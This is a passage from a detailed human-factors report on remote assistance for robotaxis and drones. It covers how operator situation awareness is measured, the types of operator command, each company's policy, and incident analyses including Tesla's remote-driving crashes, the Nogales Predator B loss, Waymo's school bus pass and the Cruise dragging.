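| Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) | Operators rate their own awareness | Captures confidence more than knowledge |
| Observer rating | An expert watches and scores the operator's behaviour | Misses whatever does not show in behaviour |
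| Eye tracking | A camera records where the operator looks | People can look at something without understanding it |
| Performance | Researchers count collisions or episodes of harsh braking | Luck can hide poor awareness |

Endsley's SAGAT has the advantage that each answer is right or wrong. Linkov and Vanžura suggest asking remote drivers about the slope of the road and the car's speed, which they cannot feel, and about the quality of the connection, which they may overlook. Mutzenich and colleagues object that a fixed list of questions limits what people can show. An operator who was aware of the weather throughout, for example, gets no credit for it unless a question covers it.

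Blanking the screen can also distort comparisons between experienced and inexperienced drivers. Linkov and Vanžura cite an experiment in which the experienced drivers gave better answers when the screen went black, but not when the last image stayed visible. An operator helping a stopped car can see the picture the whole time, so a test that relies on memory could exaggerate the value of experience for that job. Memory still matters, though, for anything that has moved out of view.

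SART is quicker and works anywhere, because people simply rate their experience on a set of scales. The usual score is:

SART score = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation seems to require, and supply is how much attention the person feels able to give. Suppose an operator looking at the delivery van rates understanding at 15, demand at 15 and supply at 20, for a score of 20. If poor video hides the courier, the street looks calmer and the operator may rate demand at only 9. The score then rises to 26, even though the operator knows less about the scene.

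### Why confidence and accuracy part

Endsley compared self-ratings of situation awareness with objective tests such as SAGAT and found that the two did not correlate. She concluded that self-ratings measure how confident people are in their awareness, and warned that high confidence combined with low awareness could be especially dangerous.

Similarly, in the motorway experiment, Lu, Coster and de Winter found no significant correlation between how difficult people found the task and how accurately they did it. People correctly felt that longer clips made the task easier, but those who found it easiest were not reliably the most accurate. A company should therefore not rely on operators' own opinions to find out who needs more training.

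When designers compare displays, people's sense of how easy a scene feels can also mislead them about where a display helps. In the experiment with boxes around hazards, Srinivasan and colleagues found that the boxes made scenes feel easier when a visible pedestrian was about to step out or when somebody appeared suddenly. Yet people did not identify these hazards significantly more often, perhaps partly because they already spotted most of the sudden ones without help. Detection improved in the scenes with indirect warning signs, but those scenes felt no easier.

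People seem to judge their understanding of a scene partly by how coherent it seems, and a scene can seem coherent even when something is missing. Schemas make this worse by filling gaps with plausible details. In ordinary driving, a near miss soon corrects a false belief, but a remote operator may have moved on to another vehicle before the consequences of their advice become clear. Training could partly make up for this by asking operators what is behind a van, for example, and how sure they are, then showing them what happened next.

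Eye tracking can assess an operator's awareness without asking them questions. The participants in the motorway experiment glanced at the mirrors often in the first few seconds, then less as they settled on the road ahead. *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness in automated driving* proposes using the number of fixations per second (how often the eyes come to rest on something) as a live measure of awareness. But an operator's gaze may also settle because they are bored or have fixed on the wrong object. A more dependable use would be to check whether an operator had looked at the rear camera before advising the car to reverse.

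### Out of the loop

Watching a vehicle from the start does not guarantee awareness either. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. Operators get little practice but have to step in when something unusual happens. Bainbridge also noted that operators in industrial plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing, and by that standard a robotaxi operator gets almost no preparation.

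In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this problem with a simulated car navigation task. People made decisions with computer help ranging from none to full automation, and then the computer failed. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Intermediate levels, at which people still took part in the decisions, did less harm. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from actively working on the problem to passively watching.

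Remote monitoring carries the same risk, because a person may look at a moving vehicle for hours without thinking about what it is doing. Operators who monitor vehicles therefore need some task that keeps them thinking about the vehicles. Operators who only answer requests have a different problem. They were never following the vehicle, so they need a good briefing.

Automation can improve awareness as well as reduce it. Linkov and Vanžura cite experiments in which adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, improved drivers' awareness in normal conditions by letting them focus more on the rest of the road. The benefit disappears if drivers use their phones instead, and a remote operator who is monitoring a vehicle and has nothing to do has plenty of opportunity for that.

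### Boredom, fatigue and interruptions

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Bainbridge cited this work as a reason not to expect anyone to watch for rare faults all day.

In 2013 Mary Cummings and colleagues tested people for four hours in a simulated control room for unmanned vehicles that needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted for almost half the time. The second-best performer was distracted for nearly a third of the time but did well by checking the screen at regular intervals. Brief distraction may therefore be tolerable when the vehicles can wait, as stopped robotaxis often can. It would be much more dangerous for an operator who is supposed to press a stop button within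 a second or two.

Night work makes it harder to stay alert, and US Air Force drone crews on rotating shifts have reported high levels of fatigue. Staffing centres in different time zones could help. When it is midnight in Arizona, it is mid-afternoon in the Philippines, so operators there could cover the American night during their own day. The connection is slower, but for operators who only advise the vehicle, fatigue could be a bigger problem than an extra tenth of a second of delay.

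Companies can also fill quiet periods with other work. One expert whom Wolf and Diermeyer consulted said remote driving would be profitable only if operators used their waiting time for tasks such as monitoring the fleet. The extra work relieves boredom but adds interruptions. Linkov and Vanžura cite research in which just hearing a text message arrive lowered drivers' awareness for the next 10 to 30 seconds.

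Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, concluded that an operator could work on another task while controlling an off-road vehicle, but that only some tasks would be suitable and that keeping the operator aware of the vehicle would be a problem. Reviewing a recorded drive would probably be suitable, since the operator can pause it at any point, but a phone call with an upset passenger would not.

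### Aids that shorten the catch-up

The difference between 29 and 162 seconds in the off-road trials is the clearest sign that a stated reason helps, even if it overstates the size of the benefit. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes a more recent experiment that shows how much weight people give to such messages. In it, 24 people each monitored between three and nine simulated vehicles at a time and called for a colleague when one seemed stuck. Each video came with a message giving the reason for any stop, such as congestion, and a timer showing how long the stop had lasted. A border around the video was green while the vehicle moved, amber after a 10-second stop that was probably temporary, and red if the vehicle might not be able to continue.

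The participants intervened 92% of the time when a vehicle asked for help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. These figures measure how often the participants agreed with the vehicle, not how well they understood the street, since they could have scored just as well by following its requests without checking the video.

At the end of each trial, Bogg and Birrell left out one amber warning, expecting participants to overlook a vehicle that needed help. Instead, participants intervened more often, whether or not the vehicle needed help. The researchers attribute this to an urge to act when something seems unfinished. But green meant that the vehicle was moving, and the border apparently stayed green around a vehicle that had plainly stopped. A simpler explanation is that participants may have taken this for a fault, in which case calling for help was sensible.

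An explanation such as "Picking up a passenger" can also go out of date, since it is convincing after 10 seconds but doubtful after a minute. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and the screen didn't show whether the passengers were making progress. Participants suggested adding a camera inside the vehicle or sending further messages, either of which would have let them tell a slow passenger from a stuck car.

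Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a reassuring message when all is well and no message when its software's assessment is uncertain. Silence might well prompt someone to look, but the off-road trials suggest that it would prepare them poorly, since operators took by far the longest when they had no stated cause. Software that cannot identify the cause of a stop could still list what it has ruled out, such as a sensor fault or a blocked path, which would narrow the operator's search.

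The best evidence for replay comes from the motorway experiment. Lu, Coster and de Winter made two versions of each of their 24 traffic scenes. Both versions ended at the same moment, but one started earlier. People who saw the longer version judged relative speeds better in 23 of the 24 scenes and positions better in 20. Seeing more of what led up to a moment therefore helps people understand it, and a replay lets an operator see more.

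The participants watched at normal speed, however, and had no live picture to follow at the same time. A ten-second replay takes five seconds even at double speed, and the street can change in that time, so the live picture should stay on the screen next to the replay. Replay is probably most useful for working out causes and intentions, such as whether the driver of the van in front has just got out. It is less useful for deciding whether the gap beside the van is free now.

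A map helps with the first step, getting one's bearings. Jill Drury and colleagues compared map-based and video-based interfaces for rescue robots, and found that the map gave operators a better sense of where the robot was, while video made them more aware of its immediate surroundings. A robotaxi operator needs both. A small map that also showed each camera's direction would have helped the operator who drove his robot into the crowd. But a map shows the street as it was when last surveyed, and it is most likely to be wrong at roadworks, where a car may well need help.

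## What the operator can tell the vehicle to do

Once an operator understands why a car has stopped, they can help it in ways that range from driving it themselves with a steering wheel and pedals to answering a yes-or-no question from the software. An operator could use any of these inputs to get the robotaxi past the delivery van it is stuck behind, but the type of input determines what they have to know, how much delay they can tolerate and which mistakes they are likely to make.

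### Wheel and pedals

A remote driver steers the car round a van and can change course halfway if somebody steps out. They need to know nearly everything a driver on board would know, including the distance to the corner of the van, the car's speed and whether anything is coming the other way. They need it continuously, so even a short delay can make them correct too late and too much.

Taking over is another weak point. The car may have stopped with its front wheels turned left while the operator's steering wheel is centered. Unless the system aligns them first, the car may set off in a direction the operator did not intend.

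Some operators still want direct control. In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) had 14 people who had operated vehicles remotely, or developed systems for doing so, try a tablet interface with commands such as "Bypass from Left". Four of them preferred a wheel and pedals for merging at a busy junction. One said she would want to swerve if a motorcycle entered the junction. But delay does the most harm when an operator has to swerve suddenly, so her example is a better argument for having the car avoid collisions by itself.

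### Short, slow moves

Tesla's operators can nudge a car a short distance forwards or backwards, which might give the robotaxi enough room to pull out from behind the van. The operator needs to know what is immediately around the car, including low objects near the bumper. Tesla did not specify in its letter to Senator Markey whether each nudge covers a fixed distance or continues until the operator stops the car. If the distance is fixed, a second of delay does little harm as long as the space stays clear, but if the operator has to stop the car, any delay makes it travel further.

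Waymo's 2 mph tool is for a car that has stopped on a fast road in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained operator prompts it to move onto the shoulder with its steering at a fixed angle. The car then follows a circle:

turning radius = distance between axles ÷ tan(steering angle)

With 3 m between the axles and a steering angle of 10 degrees, the car turns in a circle with a radius of about 17 m. To move 3 m sideways, it has to travel about 10 m, which takes 11 seconds at 2 mph. A lorry doing 65 mph covers more than 300 m in that time, so the operator has to look a long way back before starting. Hitting something is less serious at such a low speed, but the car is in the way of traffic for longer.

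Operators are also tempted to string small moves together. An operator who makes ten in a row is in effect driving with buttons, which are less precise than a steering wheel.

### Drawn paths and waypoints

An operator can also mark a line or a few points past the van and let the software steer and control the speed. To do this, they need to judge widths and whether a surface is fit to drive on. A delay of several seconds is harmless if nothing moves, but otherwise the path may no longer be safe. One of Tener and Lanir's experts described the problem as having to "create something static in a dynamic world".

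Precision depends on where the operator draws. In a camera picture, the distance to a point on flat ground follows from how far below the horizon it appears:

distance = camera height ÷ tan(angle below the horizon)

Suppose the camera is 1.5 m above the ground and records 32 pixels per degree. If an operator aims at a point 20 m away but clicks 5 pixels too high in the video, the point lands about 0.8 m too far ahead. At 50 m, the same error moves it 5 m. On a map, a 5-pixel error is the same distance everywhere, which is a good reason to have operators place points on a map, as Tener and Lanir did. The operator should still compare the path with the video, because the map may not show a new obstacle.

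The operator can also mark a corridor instead of a line, so the drawing can be less precise. Tener and Lanir cite work by Schitz and colleagues in which the operator defines an obstacle-free area and the vehicle calculates its own path within it. This leaves fine measurement to the vehicle's sensors, which are better at it.

### Choosing a manoeuvre

An operator choosing from a list needs to know what each option would do and which suits the situation, but does not have to measure anything. The software determines when the vehicle moves, so a delay of several seconds is usually acceptable.

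In an example from Motional's letter, a car stops because of unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area and sends the operator a proposed plan. The operator can approve the plan or suggest another, such as making two lane changes in a row to get past a blockage instead of waiting for it to clear.

The list may not contain a good option. In Tener and Lanir's study, four experts were reluctant to use the U-turn suggested at the busy junction because it would take the car away from its planned route without getting it into the traffic. An operator under time pressure might pick the least bad suggestion, so the list should always include "wait" and "none of these".

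### Correcting a label

Sometimes the operator can help more by telling the vehicle what an object is than by giving it a route. If the vehicle's software has mistaken the parked van for one waiting in a queue, the operator can correct the mistake and let the software plan a way past. Tener and Lanir's interface uses an idea from Majstorovic and colleagues, in which the operator selects an object and marks it as free space, a static object or a dynamic object. For example, the vehicle may detect something moving ahead but be unable to tell whether it is a falling rock or a plastic bag.

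To label an object, the operator has to recognise it but does not need to know its exact position. The label on a parked van can stay correct for minutes, but if an object moves, its label has to move with it. Otherwise, a correction meant for a bag could be applied to whatever is now in the bag's place.

A wrong label can be more dangerous than a wrong path because it changes the information that the software uses to check its plan. The software can reject a path that an operator draws through a pedestrian, but it may accept one through somebody lying in the road if the operator has labeled that person as free space. A cautiously designed vehicle would keep checking an object with its sensors and approach slowly even after the operator had labeled it as free space.

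### Answering yes or no

A yes-or-no question leaves the operator the least to decide. The operator might have to say whether a van is parked or whether the car may cross the centre line. Some of Waymo's requests are even simpler, such as checking whether anyone is in the car or whether it is clean. The operator needs to establish only one fact, and a slow answer does no harm if that fact is unlikely to change.

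The usual weakness is that the question doesn't cover everything relevant. For example, an operator can correctly answer that the van is parked but have no way to add that the courier is about to step back into the gap.

An operator's mistakes can have serious consequences even when the operator only answers the vehicle's questions and cannot steer it. With one click, May Mobility's operators can approve choices that may take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus did so after an operator gave it wrong information.

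### What each company allows

In the letters filed with Interiano's, all seven companies except Tesla told Markey that their operators do not drive vehicles remotely.

| Company | Remote driving | What operators can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | As a last resort, taking over at 2 mph or less, with a limit of 10 mph | Nudge the car, change its path or destination, restart its systems, lock and unlock the doors |
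| Waymo | No, apart from the 2 mph tool, which it has never used outside training | Answer questions, suggest paths |
| Zoox | No | Assess the scene, suggest a path |
| May Mobility | No | Approve the vehicle's proposals or suggest others |
| Motional | No | Approve a plan, suggest another path, direct the vehicle to move or stop |
| Nuro | No | Give "limited, structured input" |
| Aurora | No | Give information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure |

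Tesla argues that direct control lets an operator promptly move a car out of a bad position, without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. If Motional's operators cannot solve a problem, the car instead stays in a minimal risk condition and the company may send someone out.

Aurora's letter gives a security argument for banning remote driving. Its trucks do not accept remote steering, braking or acceleration commands from anyone, so a hacker who broke into the system could not drive them remotely. This is an advantage for a heavy truck on a motorway. The case for Tesla's approach is stronger on slow city streets, where a stuck car can hold up an ambulance and low speeds make mistakes less dangerous.

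The distinction between advice and driving is also less clear than it appears in the table. With Waymo's 2 mph tool, a person decides when the car moves, and the steering stays at a fixed angle. SAE counts performing even part of the driving task in real time as remote driving, so using the tool arguably qualifies.

The six companies that rule out remote driving all let the automated driving system refuse unsafe advice, and May Mobility's system can also adjust or delay it. Tener and Lanir argue that the operator should have the final say over a "logical" constraint, such as a solid line the car must cross to get around an animal, but not over a physical obstacle, such as a wall.

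That rule works for lines and walls, but it is harder to apply to two of their other examples, in which the operator should be able to overrule the software about a shadow but not about a deep puddle. The software may detect either one as a dark patch on the road, and may request help because it cannot distinguish them. Someone has to be able to overrule the software in such cases, and a very low speed would limit the damage if they were wrong.

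### Tesla's remotely driven crashes

US companies have to report crashes involving automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Tesla kept its crash descriptions confidential until May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* covers two crashes in Austin, Texas, in which a remote operator was driving. Both cars had a safety monitor on board but no passengers.

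In July 2025, a car would not move forward, and the monitor asked for help. The operator took control, sped up, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and the operator drove into a barricade at a construction site at 9 mph.

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes a third crash, in May 2026. The car had stopped on a dead-end street. While an operator was helping it, it went onto a grassy slope and struck what Tesla called "a hidden tree stump" in its report, at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt.

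There have been more crashes since. In an investment newsletter, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) counts five remotely driven crashes in the federal data up to September 2026, out of 43 robotaxi crashes that Tesla has reported since July 2025. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or could not continue when the operator took over.

The way Tesla recorded these crashes makes them hard to find. According to Motorhead, two of the five reports do not list a remote operator in the field for the driver. These are probably the two from Austin, because Electrek found that the Houston report was the first in which Tesla listed one there. All five reports list the ADS as engaged, although they describe a person driving. Anyone who relied on these fields alone could blame the software for an operator's mistake.

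The published descriptions also do not show what the operators could see. They omit the delay, the video quality, the cameras in use and whether the screen marked the obstacle. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the operator in July 2025 missed the fence, saw it too late, or saw it and pressed the wrong pedal.

A fence and a barricade are large enough for a working camera to show clearly, so poor image detail seems unlikely to explain the Austin crashes. But grass may have hidden the stump, or it may have been too close to the car for the operator to see. If the operator was looking through a camera 1.4 m above the ground, over a bonnet whose front edge was 0.9 m high and 1.5 m ahead, a stump 30 cm tall would disappear behind the bonnet when it was 1.8 m from the front of the car. At 2 mph, the operator would then drive towards it for two seconds without seeing it, unless there was another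 camera in the bumper.

The two Austin cars were travelling just below Tesla's 10 mph limit. With a loop delay of half a second and a reaction time of just under 0.6 seconds, a car at 9 mph travels more than 4 m before it starts to respond. At 2 mph it travels about 1 m and would hit an obstacle with a twentieth of the energy. Covering 20 m takes 5 seconds at 9 mph and 22 seconds at 2 mph, so a lower limit would add little time to most rescues. Tesla could allow exceptions for a car in real danger.

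This evidence does not give a crash rate, because Tesla does not disclose how often its operators drive. Electrek points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but successful interventions produce no crash report. Motorhead notes that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox describe a remote operator driving. This is expected, since neither company allows remote driving, and it does not show whether any crashes followed bad advice from an operator.

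Markey had asked each company to describe any crash that remote assistance had contributed to. Tesla did not answer that question in its March 2026 letter, although both Austin crashes had already happened.

Direct control may become more important to Tesla. In September 2026, the company began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the car has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals. A police officer therefore cannot simply get into a stuck Cybercab and drive it out of the way.

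### Testing commands with experienced operators

Tener and Lanir designed their interface for a tablet that would stand beside a steering wheel and pedals, so that an operator could switch between guiding and driving. The main screen shows the vehicle from behind and above. A menu next to it lists commands that suit the problem, and a second tab contains all the others. The operator can also draw a route or select an object in the scene.

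The researchers built a clickable prototype with 175 screens from simulated images. It covered three situations: police blocking the road, a merge into heavy traffic, and an obstacle such as a fallen tree. The 14 participants, many of whom had operated military ground vehicles, worked through these situations in video calls of about 90 minutes. They thought aloud as they clicked and tried several ways to solve each problem, then filled out questionnaires and answered questions.

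All but one considered it realistic and desirable to guide a vehicle with such commands, though four said it depended on the situation. One estimated that commands would be enough in seven out of ten cases. The one who disagreed thought commands would work only where all vehicles were automated.

On a usability scale where 1 is best and 7 is worst, the interface scored 2.78, compared with an average of 2.82 in earlier studies of other systems. It scored better than average for usefulness (2.36 versus 2.80) but worse for the quality of information (3.46 versus 3.02). With only 14 participants, differences of this size could easily be due to chance. The interface seems to have been about as usable as a typical product, at least for people clicking through still pictures.

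The comments are more informative than the scores. Five participants wanted changes to the "Progress Slowly" command, and one asked whether the car would move a fixed distance or creep forward and then stop. Six wanted to see all around the vehicle, especially behind it, for manoeuvres such as U-turns. Three worried that the view from behind the vehicle looked like a video game and might make operators less careful.

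The study could not show whether commands are safer or faster than remote driving. Participants did not drive, the traffic did not move, and they could not judge the speed of other vehicles. They could draw a route only through points that the researchers had prepared, and little could go wrong in the prototype. Tener and Lanir acknowledge these limits and plan a direct comparison. They also point out that an operator still has to watch while the vehicle carries out a command, which could use up much of the time saved by not steering.

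The design also assumes that the vehicle can usually identify why it has stopped and suggest suitable commands. When it cannot, the operator has to diagnose the problem and search the full list. A test of the interface should include such cases, which took operators by far the longest in Scholtz and colleagues' off-road trials.

### The Predator B crash at Nogales

A drone crash in 2006 shows how a familiar control can have an unexpected effect. On the night of 25 April, US Customs and Border Protection was patrolling the Mexican border with a Predator B, a drone with a 20 m wingspan. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) reconstructs the crash.

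The control station in Arizona had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot flew the drone from one, and a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the other. Each console had a "condition lever", whose function depended on whether that console was being used to fly the drone or operate the camera.

| Lever position | On the console flying the drone | On the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
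| Forward | Lets fuel flow to the engine | Opens the camera's iris to let in more light |
| Middle | Cuts off the fuel | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. That position was sensible for the camera, but it would stop the engine if the console was then used to fly the aircraft.

Shortly after 3 a.m., the pilot's console froze and he decided to fly from the camera console. He was supposed to follow a checklist and match the camera console's levers to those on his own console first, but he was in a hurry and did not use it. When he transferred control at 3:32:57, a lever in the middle position on the camera console cut off the fuel.

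An engine warning appeared four seconds later on a lower screen, among other warnings that the system did not rank by urgency. The upper screen did not show engine data because camera operators did not need it. An alarm also sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and a technician in the room thought it meant they had lost the satellite link.

The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why, and he concluded that the second console had frozen too. He and the technician then switched off the radio link, which should have made the drone climb and follow its lost-link route. But without engine power it could only descend, and it soon dropped too low for the station's radio to reach it.

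Another pilot, who had been the first pilot's instructor, arrived shortly after they had switched off the link and saw that the console's controls were in the wrong position. By then they could no longer contact the drone, which crashed within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB found that the second console had been working all along. Just over two minutes passed between the transfer and the loss of all data, and the investigators believed that the first pilot could have restarted the engine if he had quickly recognised the problem.

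The NTSB named the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor from the control station as the probable cause. Other facts in the investigation make it hard to put most of the blame on the pilot. He had only 27 hours on the Predator B. Most of his drone experience was on an earlier model, whose console had no such lever to match, and his records listed no specific training in switching consoles. The station's log showed 16 freezes in less than five months, which may have made another freeze seem the obvious explanation when the drone began to sink.

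NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) puts more emphasis on the design. It describes a similar event in 2004, nearly two years before the Nogales crash, when a US Coast Guard crew switched positions on a closely related drone and accidentally cut off the fuel. The crew restarted the engine.

One proposal after the crash was to block the transfer whenever the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. This is better protection than a checklist, because a pilot with a frozen console is likely to be in a hurry. But the screen would have to show which lever to move, or the block could leave the pilot unable to control the aircraft from either console.

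### Mode confusion and missing feedback

Mode confusion occurs when a person thinks a system is in one mode while it is in another, so that a familiar action has an unexpected effect. In the early 1980s the psychologist Donald Norman suggested that designers could prevent such errors by avoiding modes, marking them clearly, or using different commands in each mode so that a slip does no harm. A separate control for the camera's iris would have prevented the Nogales crash.

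Tener and Lanir's interface for operating cars remotely shows whether the vehicle, a "Remote Assistant" or a "Remote Driver" has control, but one participant thought that control had passed to a passenger in the car. The "Remote Assistant" label may also mislead people by suggesting that the operator has taken over when the ADS is still driving. It would be clearer to show who is steering and who is watching for obstacles.

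This matters most where the same operator can both advise and drive, as at Tesla. An operator who usually gives advice may get used to the car stopping for obstacles by itself. Tesla's letter lists limits on speed and acceleration during direct control but does not mention whether the car still brakes for obstacles. If the car does not, operators could rely on protection that is no longer there. There is no evidence on whether this contributed to any of the crashes.

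Missing feedback can also lead an operator to repeat a command by mistake. Suppose an operator tells a car to move forward half a metre and it doesn't move. The network may have lost the command, the car may have rejected it, or the car may be waiting for a cyclist to pass. If the screen looks the same in each case, the operator may press the button again, and the car may then move a full metre. To prevent this, the car could ignore repeated commands until it has dealt with the first one, and the interface could show whether the car has accepted the command and, if not, why.

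Where these messages appear also matters. Several of Tener and Lanir's experts said they might miss a warning at the edge of the screen because the video took up so much of their attention. One suggested showing on the video itself how far "Progress Slowly" would move the vehicle. A refusal could appear there too. At Nogales, the only message that explained why the drone was sinking was on a lower screen, mixed in with less urgent warnings.

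## How questions, labels and alerts shape what operators see

Software or another person usually chooses what an operator looks at first. Before a robotaxi's video opens on the screen, the car's software has selected when to request help, which views to show and what question to display beside them. In some operations another person makes these choices, such as an analyst who tells a drone crew what is in the picture. Either way, the operator has an idea of the scene before examining it.

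If the robotaxi behind the delivery van sends the question "Is this van waiting in a queue?", the operator will look past the van for other stopped traffic. If the question is "Can I pass this parked van on the left?", the operator will look at the gap beside the van, even though the picture is the same. The second question also describes the van as parked, so the operator has no particular reason to check whether somebody is sitting at the wheel.

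Changing even one word in a question can affect the answer. In 1975 Elizabeth Loftus and Guido Zanni showed students a short film of a car accident and then asked what they had seen. Students asked about "the" broken headlight, for example, rather than "a" broken headlight, were about twice as likely to report details that were not in the film (15% versus 7%) and much less likely to say "I don't know". The effect on operators is probably smaller, because they can look again, while the students had to answer from memory.

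How often the software asks also affects what operators notice. If it asks about every large yellow vehicle, the right answer will usually be "no", and people tend to miss things that are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for tools in cluttered images, as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

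Waymo's software resolves most of its own requests before an operator answers, according to the company's letter to Senator Markey. The remaining questions are therefore likely to be about scenes that are hard to interpret. The operator may also have only a few answers to choose from. *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*, an article in The Autopian, quotes a Waymo statement that requests are often multiple-choice.

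### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a vehicle in Austin, Texas, made an illegal manoeuvre after a remote operator answered one of these questions incorrectly. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident, based partly on video from the bus.

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms on the driver's side were extended. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way, in clear weather and daylight, and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

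The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed the bus, an operator in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and there was no crash.

The NTSB has established that the operator's answer was wrong, but not why the operator gave it, and it has not determined a probable cause. The headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), therefore overstates the findings. The NTSB has issued no further findings since its preliminary account of 3 March. Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a final report would probably take 12 to 24 months.

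The missing facts include what was on the operator's screen, how long they looked, and whether the software had marked the bus. The meaning of "No" is also unclear because the prompt combined two questions. The operator may have thought the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was one but its signals were off.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the operator held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The lack of a licence seems an unlikely explanation because the operator was in Michigan, while the staff without US licences who concerned Markey's office work in the Philippines. A slow connection also seems unlikely because the stop arms were out both before and after the operator answered, so a picture that was a few seconds old should still have shown them. The picture could have been frozen or blurred, or a passing car could have blocked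 the view.

The wording of the prompt does not easily explain the operator's answer either. Mentioning "active signals" in a question should, if anything, make people more likely to report seeing them, yet the operator answered "No". If most such prompts concern buses with their signals off, the operator may have answered out of habit. The operator may also have seen other drivers pass the bus and concluded that passing was allowed. These are only guesses until the NTSB publishes more.

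Waymo's cars had already passed school buses for a different reason. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release that reached most of the fleet in September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on because the software wrongly classified them as being in its way. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

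The January incident came after that update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the update. It would therefore be wrong to blame operators for the whole school bus problem. The NTSB has described an operator's wrong answer only in the 12 January incident.

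### Why the onboard check can miss a wrong answer

The onboard check can stop a car from taking a blocked path, but in Austin the lane ahead was apparently clear. Driving on was wrong because of what the lights and stop arms meant, which was the subject of the software's question. Once the software accepted "No", it treated the vehicle ahead as an ordinary stopped bus, which cars may pass. The check relied on that wrong answer, so it could not catch the error.

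To notice the mistake, the software needs some other evidence about the signals. It presumably had some, because the car had stopped. One way to use this evidence is to treat the operator's answer as a clue rather than a settled fact. The chance that the signals are on after the operator has said "No" is:

chance = (A × M) ÷ (A × M + B × C)

A is the software's estimate that the signals are on, and B is its estimate that they are off. M is how often operators say "No" when the signals are on, and C is how often they say "No" when the signals are off.

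Suppose, hypothetically, that the software estimates a 70% chance that the signals are on. Operators wrongly say "No" 5% of the time when the signals are on, and correctly say "No" 98% of the time when they are off. After a "No", there is an 11% chance that the signals are on. If the scene is so hard to read that operators wrongly say "No" 30% of the time, that chance rises to 42%. In both cases the car should wait or ask again.

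If a car never put an operator's answer ahead of its own estimate, it would stay stopped at the empty bag in SAE's example. The weight it gives an answer should depend on what happens if the answer is wrong. Wrongly telling the car that a school bus's signals are on wastes perhaps a minute, but wrongly telling it they are off could lead it to pass a bus that is picking up children and kill someone. Waymo has not published how its software weighs an operator's answer against the software's own estimate.

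### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

The software in Austin sent a question and waited for an answer. On 2 October 2023, a San Francisco robotaxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned, instead acted on a label that its own software had assigned incorrectly, before anyone could question it.

A human driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her with its front bumper and ran over her. According to Cruise, the software classed this as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over towards the kerb instead of making an emergency stop, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). A map error contributed, because the software did not register that the car was already in the outermost lane.

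*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two reports Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other from the engineering firm Exponent.

| Time after impact | The car | The remote staff in Arizona |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph and records a side impact | Not connected |
| 1.8 s | Stops, then moves off again about a twentieth of a second later | Not connected |
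| Within seconds | Pulls over | Receive a 3-second clip of the collision only |
| Within 5 s | Still pulling over | Connect to slightly delayed video and sound |
| 8.8 s | Comes to rest | Connected |
| 3 min | Stationary | Receive a 14-second clip that omits the dragging |
| 8 min | Stationary | Emergency crews ask them to keep the car still |

The staff had no realistic chance to prevent the dragging. If they connected at five seconds, they had less than four seconds before the car stopped, and operators in Scholtz and colleagues' off-road trials had needed about 29. The car stopped because its software detected a slipping wheel, and the software never recognised that a person was underneath.

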